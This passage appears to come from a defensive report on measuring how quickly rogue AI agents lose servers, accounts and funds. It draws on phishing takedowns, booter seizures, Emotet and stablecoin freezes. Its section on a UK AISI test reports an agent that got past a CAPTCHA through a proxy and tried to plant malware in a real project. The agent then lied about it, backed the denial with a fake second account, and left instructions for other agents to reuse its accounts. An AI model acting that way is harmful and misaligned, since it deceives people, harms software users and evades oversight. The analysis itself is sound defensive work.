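The image sites also provide a real example of censoring. In April 2008, 54 of the 2,585 sites reported during 2007 still had not removed the images, and they had been online for 338 days on average. The mean lifetime is 562 hours if these sites are excluded and 719 hours if each is counted at its age so far, which is still too low because the sites were still running. Including them, though they were only about 2% of the cases, raised the mean by more than a quarter but the median only from 264 to 288 hours.

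How long a rogue agent's server survives will depend largely on whether the agent has a victim with the means to complain. If an agent impersonated a bank, the bank would be trying to get it taken down within hours. An agent that rented a server, paid its bills and did no visible harm would be more like the pharmacies. It could stay online for months after a researcher found it, so a single average survival time would not represent either kind of agent.

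### Takedown figures since 2017

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a takedown service through the security company Netcraft. According to Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026), the service carried out 1.2 million takedowns over the past year, and more than half of the phishing URLs came down within one hour. That is much faster than the 20-hour median of 2007, though the cases differ, as does the point from which the time was measured.

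The figure comes from the company that carries out the takedowns, which gives no mean and no account of the slower half. The figure is also easy to misquote, because a takedown, a campaign and a URL are different units. In the UK government's *Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks*, the minister credits the service with removing 1.2 million phishing campaigns, half of them within an hour of detection. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year* reports that in 2021 the service dealt with 11,001 phishing campaigns that imitated the British government, comprising 49,228 URLs, or about 4.5 per campaign.

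The service's earlier figures cannot simply be joined into a trend:

- **First year of the programme:** the average time to take down sites that imitated government services fell from 42 hours to 10, according to ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK*.
- **2017:** the median for phishing sites hosted in the UK fell from 26 hours to three, as Graham Cluley's *One year later, the UK’s Active Cyber Defence is seeing good results* reports.
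- **2021:** the median for government-themed phishing campaigns was 14 hours, five hours shorter than in 2020.
- **2022:** the median was one hour for cryptocurrency investment scams and 25.5 hours for mail servers, while the next five attack types had a combined median of 56 hours, according to NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year*.

Takedown times from different sources are a poor guide to change over time. Taking one figure from each period could give 10 hours, 3 hours, 14 hours and then 1 hour, but that list mixes means with medians, UK hosting with hosting anywhere, and phishing with investment scams. Comparisons within one source are more useful because they at least describe the same kind of attack. They suggest real improvement in 2017 and again in 2021.

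Even within a single series, criminals can change the average by changing hosts. SecurityWeek reports that NameCheap, a domain and hosting company, hosted 2.5% of government-themed phishing in 2019 and 28.8% in 2020, while the median availability of the sites it hosted rose from 20 hours to 47. The overall figure would therefore have worsened even if every other host had removed sites as quickly as before. NameCheap may have had more reports than its staff could handle, or it may have attracted phishing sites that were harder to deal with, and the medians alone don't show which.

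Fast removal may also push criminals elsewhere. Netcraft says that the share of the world's phishing URLs hosted in the UK fell from 5% in 2016 to between 1% and 2%, and attributes part of the fall to its takedowns. But the total number of phishing sites worldwide could have stayed the same or grown.

### Servers that vanish before anyone looks

None of these series includes servers that came and went unreported. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that this can easily happen with AI agents. They built a detector for agents that employees run on office computers without approval, and tested it with synthetic agents on a single Windows workstation.

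One test agent ran for five seconds and exited before the detector scanned the computer. The new detector and the three simpler ones used for comparison all missed it. With administrator rights, the new detector could read a record showing that the Python programming language had run, but nothing in the record identified an agent. Canale and Soulis say that many home-made scripts run this briefly and continuous recording would catch what a periodic scan misses.

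Another test agent kept running but connected to its model for only about five seconds in every ten. It was connected during 18 of 40 scans made at random moments. The detector reported it 15 times, so it detected the agent in most of the scans when the agent was connected.

Defenders who look for servers at intervals can also miss ones that run only briefly, although a workplace laptop is different from a rented server and these agents weren't trying to hide. If defenders sweep the internet every I hours, a server that runs for a shorter time L has an L/I chance of being online when they look. With an hourly sweep, an agent that runs for five seconds has a one in 720 chance.

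These misses usually make recorded takedown times too long. For example, if 100 servers each run for six hours and another 100 each run for ten days, a daily sweep finds all the long-lived servers but only about 25 of the short-lived ones. Assuming for simplicity that discovery doesn't change how long servers run, the long-lived ones run for another 228 hours on average after discovery and the short-lived ones for another three. The mean takedown time over the 125 discovered servers is 183 hours.

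If the defenders now sweep every hour, they find all 200 servers, and the mean recorded takedown time falls by a third, to about 123 hours. Hosts behave as before, and every server runs for just as long. Earlier discovery slightly lengthens each recorded time because timing starts sooner, but including the short-lived servers that were previously missed lowers the average by much more.

How the missed servers skew the record depends on why they were short-lived. If hosts removed them quickly, the record makes the best hosts look slower than they are, as it did with Yahoo in 2007. If agents abandoned them after an hour, the record leaves out the most mobile agents, and the removal times mostly describe forgotten or clumsy agents, which matter least.

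Short server lifetimes can also distort takedown counts. ITPro's *NCSC neutralizes fewer cyber crime campaigns for first time in six years* (2023) reports that Britain's NCSC shut down 1.8 million malicious campaigns in 2022, a third fewer than in 2021. Much of the drop came from mail servers used for extortion, possibly because they disappeared before the NCSC could take them down. Fewer takedowns can therefore mean either that there is less crime or that criminals are changing servers faster.

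### Servers that nobody finds

Takedown time is a good measure of how hosts respond once somebody contacts them. If it rises at one host while the kind of server, the requester and the rule for removal stay the same, that is a reason to ask what has gone wrong there. Moore and Clayton could see in their data that alice.it did nothing for weeks and then started to act. Defenders could detect a similar change in how a host handles rogue agents.

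Measured lifetimes cover only the servers on the observers' list, which can omit many others. In Moore and Clayton's comparison, fake escrow services, which pose as trusted middlemen and keep the money that buyers send them, had a mean lifetime of 222 hours. That figure covers only sites known to a volunteer group that tried to remove them. Many such sites reuse the same odd sentences, so the researchers searched the web for 81 of these phrases. Each search found 9.8 domains on average, of which the volunteers had listed about 2.4, or roughly a quarter. The researchers expected the unlisted sites to last much longer.

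Defenders can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If one list has n₁ cases, another has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Moore and Clayton used capture-recapture to estimate how many websites recruited money launderers under the company name Waller Truck. Spam emails to one of the researchers had advertised 44 web addresses. Two public lists together held 18, of which 14 also appeared in the emails. The estimated total is 44 × 18 / 14, or about 57 sites. The emails and lists together contained 48, so they had missed about nine.

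The formula assumes that the total stays fixed and that a site on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Moore and Clayton acknowledge that their sites kept appearing and disappearing. Rogue agents present a further difficulty, because the same precautions could hide a server from every list. Suppose that 60 of 100 servers are easy to find and 40 are well hidden. Two teams each find 30 of the easy ones, with 15 in common, and calculate a total of 60. Their estimate is correct for the easy servers but omits all 40 hidden ones.

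## How accounts are suspended and wallets frozen

Shutting down an agent's server doesn't close its accounts or freeze its money. Any surviving copy of the agent can use them to rent another machine the same day. Defenders therefore also need to measure how quickly the agent loses access to its accounts and money, which are cut off somewhat differently from a server.

A platform can suspend an account in one step, because the account is only an entry in the platform's database. A wallet that the agent holds itself is a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from an address on a blockchain. Nobody can delete the address, and the key works as long as a copy exists. Defenders can observe a freeze by the issuer of a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency that a company pegs to a currency such as the dollar), a block at an exchange, or the agent emptying the wallet before either happens.

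### When an account stops being useful

The natural measure for accounts is *time to loss of use*, the time from discovery until the agent can no longer use the account as it did before. The event that ends use depends on the kind of account.

| Account | What ends its use | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The provider refuses the agent's requests | Accounts with other providers |
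| Hosting | The host stops the agent's servers and rents it no new ones | Copies at other hosts |
| Social or code platform | The platform blocks logins and posting | Posts, code and instructions already online |

A model provider can date an agent's loss of access precisely, from the last request the provider answered. But an agent may hold accounts with several providers. If it has three accounts and they are closed after one, two and nine days, the average is four days, but the agent had access to a model for all nine. Both the time to close each account and the time until the agent lost its last one are worth recording.

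The usual mistake with hosting would be to confuse the account with the server. If a host deletes a server but leaves the account open, it has completed only a server takedown, and the agent can rent another server from the same host a minute later.

Suspensions can also be reversed. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that Anthropic revoked the account of Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent framework, over "suspicious signals" and restored it the same day. A defender who logged only the suspension would have recorded a permanent removal. It is better to record the suspension as the time when access was lost and log any reinstatement as a separate event.

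Outsiders can't always tell whether an account has been suspended. During an outage in May 2026, the code-sharing platform GitHub wrongly told users that it had suspended their accounts. Techzine's *GitHub outage incorrectly reports accounts being suspended* attributes this to authentication problems that lasted more than three hours. A monitor that relied on those messages would have recorded takedowns that never happened. As with servers, the company's own records are better evidence.

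### What providers publish about bans

Model providers publish their grounds for banning users, but apparently very little about how quickly they act. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news report from October 2026, reviews the rules at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three can act against cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and malware, but none has published a uniform time for deciding appeals. The report also advises banned users not to open new accounts, since doing so may break the rules and count against their appeal. This advice does not indicate how many banned users return.

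If providers did publish a time from detection to ban, its meaning would depend on what they counted as detection. Suppose an automated filter flags an account on Monday, an investigator concludes on Thursday that a rogue agent runs it, and the provider bans it a minute later. The ban took three days if measured from the flag, but one minute if measured from the investigator's conclusion. Both figures are worth having, because the one-minute figure alone would hide a backlog of flagged accounts that nobody had looked at.

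A provider could also shorten its ban times by suspending accounts on weaker evidence, but some of those accounts would belong to legitimate users. Kiến Thức describes a security researcher who lost his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" and says he had not used OpenAI's services to look for vulnerabilities. By 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the ban, so outsiders can't judge who was right. Ban times would be easier to interpret next to the share of bans that the provider later reversed, although that share also depends on how easy it is to appeal.

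### Fake identities in a British government test

The best-documented case of an agent running accounts under false names comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that these are counts, not rates, because AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. The 19 actions were also not independent, since a single Mythos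 5 agent took most of them.

That agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise and tried to insert malware into it. It first tried to register with GitHub through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, but failed the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated sign-ups. When it tried a different proxy, GitHub did not show it a CAPTCHA.

Once the agent had an account, it submitted the malicious code as a bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account, posing as a user of the software, to support its denial. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes so that the second comment would look independent. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

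AISI doesn't say how long the accounts lasted, but the dates set rough limits. Its monitoring detected the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI reported the agent's account to GitHub before publishing and that GitHub suspended it. AISI published on 4 August. If GitHub had suspended the account by then, it lasted at most a week after discovery and ten days in all. The only evidence of the second account's suspension is GitHub's later confirmation to Reuters, reported in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that it had suspended the fake personas.

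Even in this case, the date of discovery is debatable. Demir spotted the malware before AISI noticed anything, but he thought he was dealing with a human hacker. By the definition used here, discovery came on 28 July, when AISI's staff traced the activity to an agent. GitHub might reasonably count from Demir's warning instead, and would then report a longer time for the same suspension.

The accounts also outlived the agent's run. According to WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026), the run lasted 34 and a half hours and ended before AISI discovered the incident. AISI found that one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. An account can therefore stay in use after the agent that registered it stops running, as long as another agent can log in.

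WorkOS also describes an agent that lost an account partway through the evaluation and appealed as though it were a person. The platform had presumably suspended the account for ordinary abuse, before anyone knew that an agent was behind it. Such an account has a lifetime but no takedown time, so records that start at discovery would leave it out, even though its suspension was the best result in the incident for the defenders.

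As in the Hugging Face break-in, the testers themselves could stop the agents, and AISI did so within an hour of the alert. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long an independent agent's accounts would last. Other cases provide even less evidence. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) dates a campaign by an "autonomous or semi-autonomous" GitHub account to between 20 and 28 February 2026. Those dates show when the account was active but don't show when it was discovered or suspended.

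### Freezing a wallet

USDT, the stablecoin that the company Tether issues, shows how a freeze works. It takes four steps:

1. Somebody reports the address. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* says that Tether works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries, and that they can ask for a freeze during an active investigation.
2. Tether decides whether to act.
3. Tether sends a transaction that adds the address to a blacklist on the blockchain.
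4. The program that keeps track of USDT balances refuses any further transfer out of the address.

The tokens stay at the address, but the agent can't spend them. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, Tether can later destroy them and issue the same amount to the authorities, which is how police take custody of the money. EMM Legal reports that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, and that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list. So a freeze can be reversed but is usually permanent. The low removal rate could reflect accurate freezes or the difficulty of challenging them.

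Tether does not automatically freeze a wallet in the second step. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that wallets belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group, kept sending huge sums in USDT even as American authorities moved to cut the group off from the US financial system. Huione was large and drew a lot of attention, so a researcher who reports a rogue agent's wallet holding a few thousand dollars may have a harder time getting it frozen. She would not have the US Treasury behind her, and there might be no identifiable victim.

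A freeze also covers only the issuer's own token. Tether can't freeze USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, though Circle can block addresses too. Bitcoin has no issuer, and no company keeps a blacklist that every computer on the network must obey. The network accepts a bitcoin payment if the signature is valid and the coins are unspent. If an agent swaps its USDT for bitcoin before the freeze, no issuer can freeze the money.

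Defenders can still stop bitcoin at an exchange, because an exchange holds its customers' coins under its own keys and can refuse a withdrawal. This works only if the agent sends its coins there. If investigators find the wallet's private key on a seized server, they can move the money themselves, as long as they do so before another copy of the agent moves it.

### Money that leaves before the freeze

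On the Tron blockchain, one authorised signer at Tether submits the freeze and a second has to confirm it. Anyone, including the wallet's owner, can see the first transaction before the freeze is confirmed. In an example that Newsio (2025) reports, the two transactions came at 11:10:12 and 11:54:51, so the owner had almost 45 minutes to move the money.

AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025) estimates that more than $78 million left wallets on Tron and Ethereum during such gaps. Digital Money Box's *Tether Delay Let $78M in Illicit Funds Slip Through, Report Finds* puts the Ethereum part at $28.5 million between November 2017 and May 2025, with an average of $365,000 per transaction, which implies only about 78 transactions. Tron would account for the other $50 million, approximately.

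These figures need some caution because AMLBot sells tools for checking cryptocurrency transactions, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Some of the owners may also have been moving money for other reasons, without noticing the pending freeze. The 45-minute figure comes from a single example, and BlockSec describes the window as "sometimes up to 44 minutes", which suggests that many are shorter.

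For comparison, BlockSec counts $1.26 billion in USDT that Tether froze on Ethereum and Tron in 2025. Even if all $78 million had left in that year, it would have equalled only about 6% of the amount frozen. These figures don't show what share of the money freezes catch, because neither includes funds that left while a victim was still writing to the police or while Tether was deciding whether to act. Those earlier stages probably last much longer than the gap between two signatures, and they leave no public record.

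The $1.26 billion is therefore hard to use as a sign of progress, because it isn't given as a share of the criminal money held in USDT. It would rise if Tether froze wallets faster, but also if criminals kept more money in USDT.

### The share of the balance immobilised

For wallets, a better measure than survival time is the share of the agent's money that defenders manage to stop:

immobilised share = (funds frozen by issuers + funds blocked at exchanges) / (balance at discovery + later deposits)

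The denominator should include deposits made after someone finds the agent's wallet, because the agent can keep earning. Transfers between the agent's own wallets do not count as deposits. Money that defenders lose track of counts as not immobilised, so the result is a minimum for the share immobilised.

In an invented case, a researcher discovers an agent's wallet at noon on Monday. It holds $10,000 in USDT.

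| Time | Event | Left in the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | Discovery | $10,000 |
| Monday 18:00 | The agent pays $1,000 for servers | $9,000 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The issuer's first signer submits the freeze | $9,000 |
| Tuesday 09:10 | The agent moves $8,000 to a new address | $1,000 |
| Tuesday 09:44 | The second signer confirms, and the freeze takes effect | $1,000 |

The issuer froze the wallet after 21 hours and 44 minutes, when 90% of the money had already gone, so the immobilised share was 10%. If the freeze had taken effect as soon as the first signer submitted it, 44 minutes earlier, the share would have been 90%, but a chart of freeze times would show almost no difference.

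The immobilised share can still rise later. If the agent sends $3,000 of the escaped money to an exchange on Wednesday and the exchange blocks it, the share rises to 40%. Defenders should therefore state when they measured the share, for example one day, one week and one month after discovery.

It also helps to state how much money was not frozen. If this agent needs $50 a day to run, the $5,000 it still holds will last 100 days. Freezing 90% of a $1 million balance would look far better as a percentage, but the remaining $100,000 would keep the same agent running for more than five years.

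### Do disposable accounts make the measures meaningless?

An agent can create a new wallet address for free and without permission. Accounts are sometimes nearly as easy to create. WorkOS reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved sign-up CAPTCHAs four times during AISI's evaluation, though WorkOS sells software to protect sign-up pages and so has a reason to stress how weak CAPTCHAs are. If agents can replace whatever they lose within minutes, how long each account or wallet lasts may matter little.

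The objection is right about wallet survival times, because an empty address survives forever and an agent can change address every hour without losing anything. But it doesn't affect the immobilised share, which tracks funds rather than addresses. In the example above, the $8,000 still counted after it moved to a new address.

For accounts, the answer depends on how long a replacement takes. If an agent uses one account at a time and holds no spares, the share of time that it has a working account can be calculated in the same way as the share of time that a returning agent is online. When a replacement takes one hour, cutting an account's life from 24 hours to 12 lowers that share only from 96% to 92%. When a replacement takes three days, the same cut lowers it from 25% to 14%. So the objection holds only for accounts that an agent can replace quickly. An agent with spare accounts would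 lose no time until they ran out.

Many accounts are harder to replace than the AISI case might suggest. Datadog Security Labs describes networks of GitHub accounts that their operators created two to five years earlier, left dormant and then used to collect data on organisations. An account with a long history looks more legitimate than a new one. An agent could buy or steal such an account, but it couldn't create one quickly. New accounts may also face more restrictions. In the AISI case, GitHub held back automated checks on the agent's code because the account had never contributed to the project.

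Model and hosting accounts often require payment and sometimes proof of identity. Opening each new account uses some of the agent's resources and gives defenders another chance to notice the agent. Bollinger and colleagues list unusual billing patterns among the traces that could expose an uncontrolled system.

Defenders should therefore report how long each kind of account survives and estimate how long agents take to replace it. As with servers, a survival curve can include accounts still open when observation ends. A fall in the average lifetime of identity-checked model accounts would be progress, provided that agents couldn't switch to a provider that asks for no identification, whereas a similar fall for free social media accounts would be little evidence of a change in the balance.

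## Whether and how fast removed infrastructure reappears

An agent that loses a server or an account may be running elsewhere within hours, or it may never return. The *reappearance share* is the share of removed cases whose lineage defenders see running again within a stated period, such as 30 days. *Reappearance time* is the time from removal to the first such sighting. Because a lineage can come back much smaller than it was, defenders also need to measure the *capacity recovered*, which is the lineage's activity after its return as a percentage of its activity before removal. Activity could be measured in active servers, infected machines, customers or daily income.

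Suppose defenders remove ten agents in one year and eight return, each after four days. The next year they remove ten more, and two return, each after one day. The defenders got rid of eight agents in the second year, up from two in the first, but the average reappearance time looks worse because it fell from four days to one.

The average reappearance time is misleading because it leaves out lineages that never return. Defenders can include them by reporting the share of all removed lineages that has returned by a given time. In the example, 80% returned within a week in the first year and only 20% in the second. A lineage that nobody has seen again is a censored case, like a server still running when a study ends. It may return later or may already have returned unnoticed, so defenders have to state how long they kept looking.

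### Booters seized in 2022 and 2023

The most detailed figures on reappearance come from police action against *booters*, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A booter subscription costs as little as a few dollars a month. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, which took about half of all working booters offline. On 5 May 2023, the authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters.

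Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured what happened next. The study was led from the University of Cambridge, and some of its authors had helped the police choose which booters to target. It combines several kinds of data:

| Source | What it shows | Amount and period |
|---|---|---|
| Seized domains, which the police pointed at a page run by the researchers | Visits to seized booters | 20.7 million requests, December 2022 to July 2023 |
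| Similarweb, a web analytics company | Estimated visits to old and new booter domains | 94 domains, October 2022 to September 2023 |
| Hopscotch and AmpPot, two networks of decoy servers | Attacks that try to bounce traffic off the decoys | 4.6 million and 9.8 million records, July 2021 to June 2023 |
| NETSCOUT, a company that sells DDoS protection | Attacks on its customers | 32.9 million records, July 2021 to June 2023 |
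| Booters' own websites | Attack counts that booters publish | 207 booters, visited every Monday, July 2021 to June 2023 |
| Hack Forums and Telegram | Conversations among users and operators | 1,704 posts and 34,438 messages, October 2022 to September 2023 |

The researchers had a list of working booters from their weekly visits before each seizure. Afterwards they watched the booters' Telegram channels, where operators announced new domain names to customers. They timed each return from midday on the day of the seizure until the new site first worked.

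| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean time to return | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Every seized booter came back by May, which suggests that seizures had stopped working, yet they could also be judged more effective because the median time to return had more than doubled. The mean time fell, so whether returns slowed depends on which average is used.

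Part of the disagreement comes from leaving out the 23 booters that stayed down. In May, at least six of the 11 seized booters (55%) were back within 42 hours, because that was the median. In December, at most 24 of the 48 (50%) were, because the 25 that returned took 66 hours on average, so at least one took longer than 42. A larger share of the seized booters was therefore back within 42 hours in May, although the median time was longer that month.

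Nine of the 11 services in the May group had already lost their domains in December and come back, so the return of all 11 is weak evidence of how a service would fare after its first seizure. The nine returned after a median of 27 hours and a mean of 39, which implies that the other two took about 100 hours on average. The nine typically had a site working within an hour of registering its domain. Vu and colleagues suggest that the operators were better prepared the second time.

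These comparisons rest on very few cases. Vu and colleagues considered the samples too small to test reliably whether return times differed between the two waves. With 11 booters, one staying down would have lowered the share that returned by nine percentage points.

The same figures also give two overall shares. Of the 59 seizures, 36 (61%) ended in a return. The seizures hit 50 different booters, of which 27 (54%) came back every time they were seized. An agent that defenders remove ten times in a year would affect the first share even more. Defenders should state whether they are counting removals or lineages.

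The 52% is harder to apply to rogue agents because police did more than seize domains. They arrested several suspected operators, and Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters to make customers distrust real ones. Two of the operators who stayed away openly gave up, offering their source code and domains for sale or looking for freelance work. The rest left quietly, and some of their messages suggest they saw the business as too risky. Agents don't face prison, so a smaller share of them might give up.

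#### Fewer visitors, but soon as many attacks

After the December seizures, the replacement booter sites together had only 10–20% of the visits that the seized sites had before. The sites that replaced the booters seized in May soon had almost no visitors.

The 10–20% reflects both the booters that never returned and the customers lost by those that did. If the 25 returning booters had been of average size before December, each recovered roughly 20–40% of its visits. For rogue agents, defenders should report both the capacity recovered by the whole removed group, which shows what the removals achieved, and the capacity recovered by each returning lineage, which shows how badly it was damaged.

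The number of attacks recovered far more than the seized booters did. Vu and colleagues compared weekly attack counts with what earlier trends and the time of year would predict. After the December seizures, counts fell in all four datasets:

| Dataset | Before, per week | After, per week |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| NETSCOUT (attacks of the type booters commonly use) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
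| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million |

The December drop lasted at most about six weeks. It may be partly seasonal, since two of the four datasets also show a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when no seizures took place. The May seizures had no clear effect on any dataset.

According to the booters' own counts, small new services made up for the lost attacks, while the two largest booters survived both waves. The seized lineages had lost most of their customers, but the market as a whole carried out nearly as many attacks as before. If defenders measured only how well removed agents recovered, they could miss other agents taking over the same victims or sources of income.

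### Malware that never went away

Reappearance time starts when infrastructure is removed, but some takedowns never remove it. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied three malware families around the time of police operations in late 2015. They used records of files that 12 million customers of the security company Symantec downloaded between October 2015 and September 2016. The records cover one day a week and list 81.5 million downloads, including the server each file came from and the program that downloaded it.

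The three families responded differently:

- **Dridex**, which steals banking details, was the target of a 60-day "sinkhole", in which defenders redirected traffic meant for its control servers. The number of servers delivering Dridex grew throughout those 60 days. It began a lasting decline only in March 2016.
- **Dorkbot**, a worm that steals data and installs other malware, lost servers in a seizure in early December. Its network activity dropped sharply but briefly, and its downloads hardly changed.
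- **Upatre**, a program that installs other malware, slowed down after Russian police arrested the operators of Dyre, a banking trojan that Upatre delivered. In mid-April it moved to different domains, many of which a program had probably generated.

These histories are hard to count in a reappearance share. Dridex was never absent, so it could not reappear. Upatre's reappearance time could be zero, because somebody was always downloading it, or five months, because it took that long to expand again on new infrastructure. Defenders need to check that a removal worked before they record a reappearance. If an agent has three servers and a host shuts down one, the lineage is still running, so a sighting of either of the other two is not a reappearance.

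It is unclear why Dridex grew. Ife and colleagues suggest that its operators may have moved to back-up servers or retaliated, but the sinkhole may also have hit the servers that controlled Dridex and missed those that delivered it. The study followed whole malware families and could not distinguish between the criminals who used each one. Ife and colleagues also warn that botnets chosen for takedown may differ from others, so the results may not apply more widely.

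Weekly checks miss short absences, just as periodic sweeps miss short-lived servers. A booter that was down for 19 hours could still appear in every weekly sample.

### Emotet's ten-month absence

Emotet, a botnet that spread through email and sold access to infected computers, had infected 1.6 million systems when authorities took it down in January 2021, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* lists participating law enforcement agencies from eight countries. They seized the botnet's control servers and later used them to clean up the infected computers. On 25 April, they triggered a mass uninstall that effectively wiped out the botnet, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*.

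Some Emotet emails still went out in the weeks after January, which *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) attributes to remnants of the inactive botnet. Counting these emails as a return would have given a reappearance time of days, but Emotet did not return until 14 November. That day, analysts monitoring Trickbot, another botnet, saw it trying to install a new program on infected computers, and their systems identified the program as Emotet. *tl;dr* (cyber.wtf, 2021) dates the first sighting to 9:26 pm, about 36 minutes after the program was apparently compiled.

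Emotet's reappearance time depends on what counts as removal and what counts as a return. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found control servers back online in November 2021, almost ten months after the seizure of Emotet's servers and less than seven months after the mass uninstall. It found few infected machines until mid-January, so if a return requires a working botnet, Emotet took about a year to reappear after the seizure.

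Any study that stopped after six months would have counted Emotet as permanently removed. Other criminal services return much sooner. Some of the booters seized in May 2023 were back after about an hour, and Vu and colleagues note that the LockBit ransomware group resurfaced a week after a police operation in 2024. A single cut-off can't capture such different return times, so defenders should report the share of removed infrastructure that has reappeared after a day, a week, a month and a year.

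How much capacity Emotet recovered depends on the unit. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, gives figures up to early March 2022 that allow three comparisons:

| Unit | Before the takedown | After the return | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected machines, in total | more than 1.6 million | about 130,000 | at most 8% |
| Infected machines, per day | about 40,000 | 6,435 | 16% |
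| Control servers, in total | more than 300 in one month | about 200 in four months | at most two-thirds |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so the comparison of control servers overstates the recovery. The daily number is also unstable, having fallen to 2,855, or 7% of the old level, shortly before it climbed to 6,435. Still, all three comparisons show that Emotet was well below its former size a few months after its return, and that it rebuilt its control servers before it had many infected machines. An agent might likewise have a new server online well before it has any income or does any harm.

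While Emotet was offline, other botnets took its place. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, found 1,660 new botnet control servers in the first quarter of 2021, up 24% from 1,337 in the previous quarter. Emotet's reappearance share was zero throughout that quarter, so it did not reflect this increase.

### When is a new server the same agent?

All these figures depend on recognising a lineage when it returns. Booters were fairly easy to recognise because their operators wanted old customers to find them. The operators announced their new addresses, and 76% of the December returns used almost the same name with a different ending, such as .net in place of .com. A rogue agent that sells a service might advertise the same way, but most agents would have no reason to.

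Even Emotet's reappearance share depends on how a lineage is defined. *What the Pack(er)?* (Ebach, 2022) counts three Emotet botnets before the takedown and two after it, with significant differences between the old and new code. If Emotet is one lineage, the share is 100%. If each botnet is a lineage and the two new botnets continue two of the old ones, the share is 67%. G DATA (2021), the German security company whose subsidiary first spotted Emotet's return, reported that the takedown had apparently destroyed Emotet's own botnet for good and that the new version ran on Trickbot's infrastructure. On that account, the share is zero if a lineage has to keep some of its machines.

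Investigators can link a new server to a removed agent by four kinds of evidence:

- **Files:** the new server holds the same text files or program as the old one.
- **Keys:** it uses the same wallet key, login key or encryption key.
- **Funds:** it spends money that came from the removed agent's wallet.
- **Behaviour:** it works in the same way, for example by contacting the same services in the same order.

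#### Four hard cases

In a hypothetical example, defenders remove ten unconnected agents, A to J. Over the next 30 days they find four suspicious servers. The first holds a copy of A that was already running before the removal. The second holds B, which has rewritten its text files and created new keys but kept its money and habits. The third holds a merger of C and D, with C's text files and habits, D's keys, and money from both. The fourth holds an agent that somebody built from the same public code as E but that has no other connection to it. Defenders find no trace of F to J.

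The table shows which removed agents each rule would count as having returned.

| Server found | Files | Keys | Funds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older copy of A | A | A | A | A |
| Rewritten copy of B | – | – | B | B |
| Merger of C and D | C | D | C and D | C |
| Unrelated agent with E's public code | E | – | – | E |
| **Reappearance share** | **30%** | **20%** | **40%** | **40%** |

For the same ten removals, the share counted as reappearing ranges from 20% to 40%, or 50% if any single match is enough. The correct share is 40%, since A, B, C and D all have a descendant running. Matching by behaviour also gives 40%, but only because wrongly including E offsets missing D. A plausible share therefore doesn't prove that the links behind it are right.

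The older copy of A is the easiest to identify, because all four rules link it to A, but it is harder to decide how to count it. It counts towards the reappearance share but not towards p in the growth condition, because it started before the removal. If defenders counted only new starts, the share would be 30%. The host's records would show when the copy started, and defenders should record that date as well as the date of the sighting.

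The merger can also distort the count, because two lineages have returned but only one server is running. Counting lineages gives two returns out of ten, and counting servers gives one. Measuring the capacity recovered would show how much this matters, because the merged agent could be doing as much as C and D did together or only as much as one of them.

Emotet's return raised a similar question. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, report that machines infected with Trickbot began to install Emotet. Trickbot had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. AdvIntel, an intelligence company cited by Trend Micro, believed that the operators of the Conti ransomware had greatly influenced Emotet's return. If so, the new Emotet combined old code with another botnet's infrastructure and possibly new backers. Whether it counts as Emotet or as part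 of Trickbot depends on whether it is identified by its code or its servers.

#### How each kind of evidence fails

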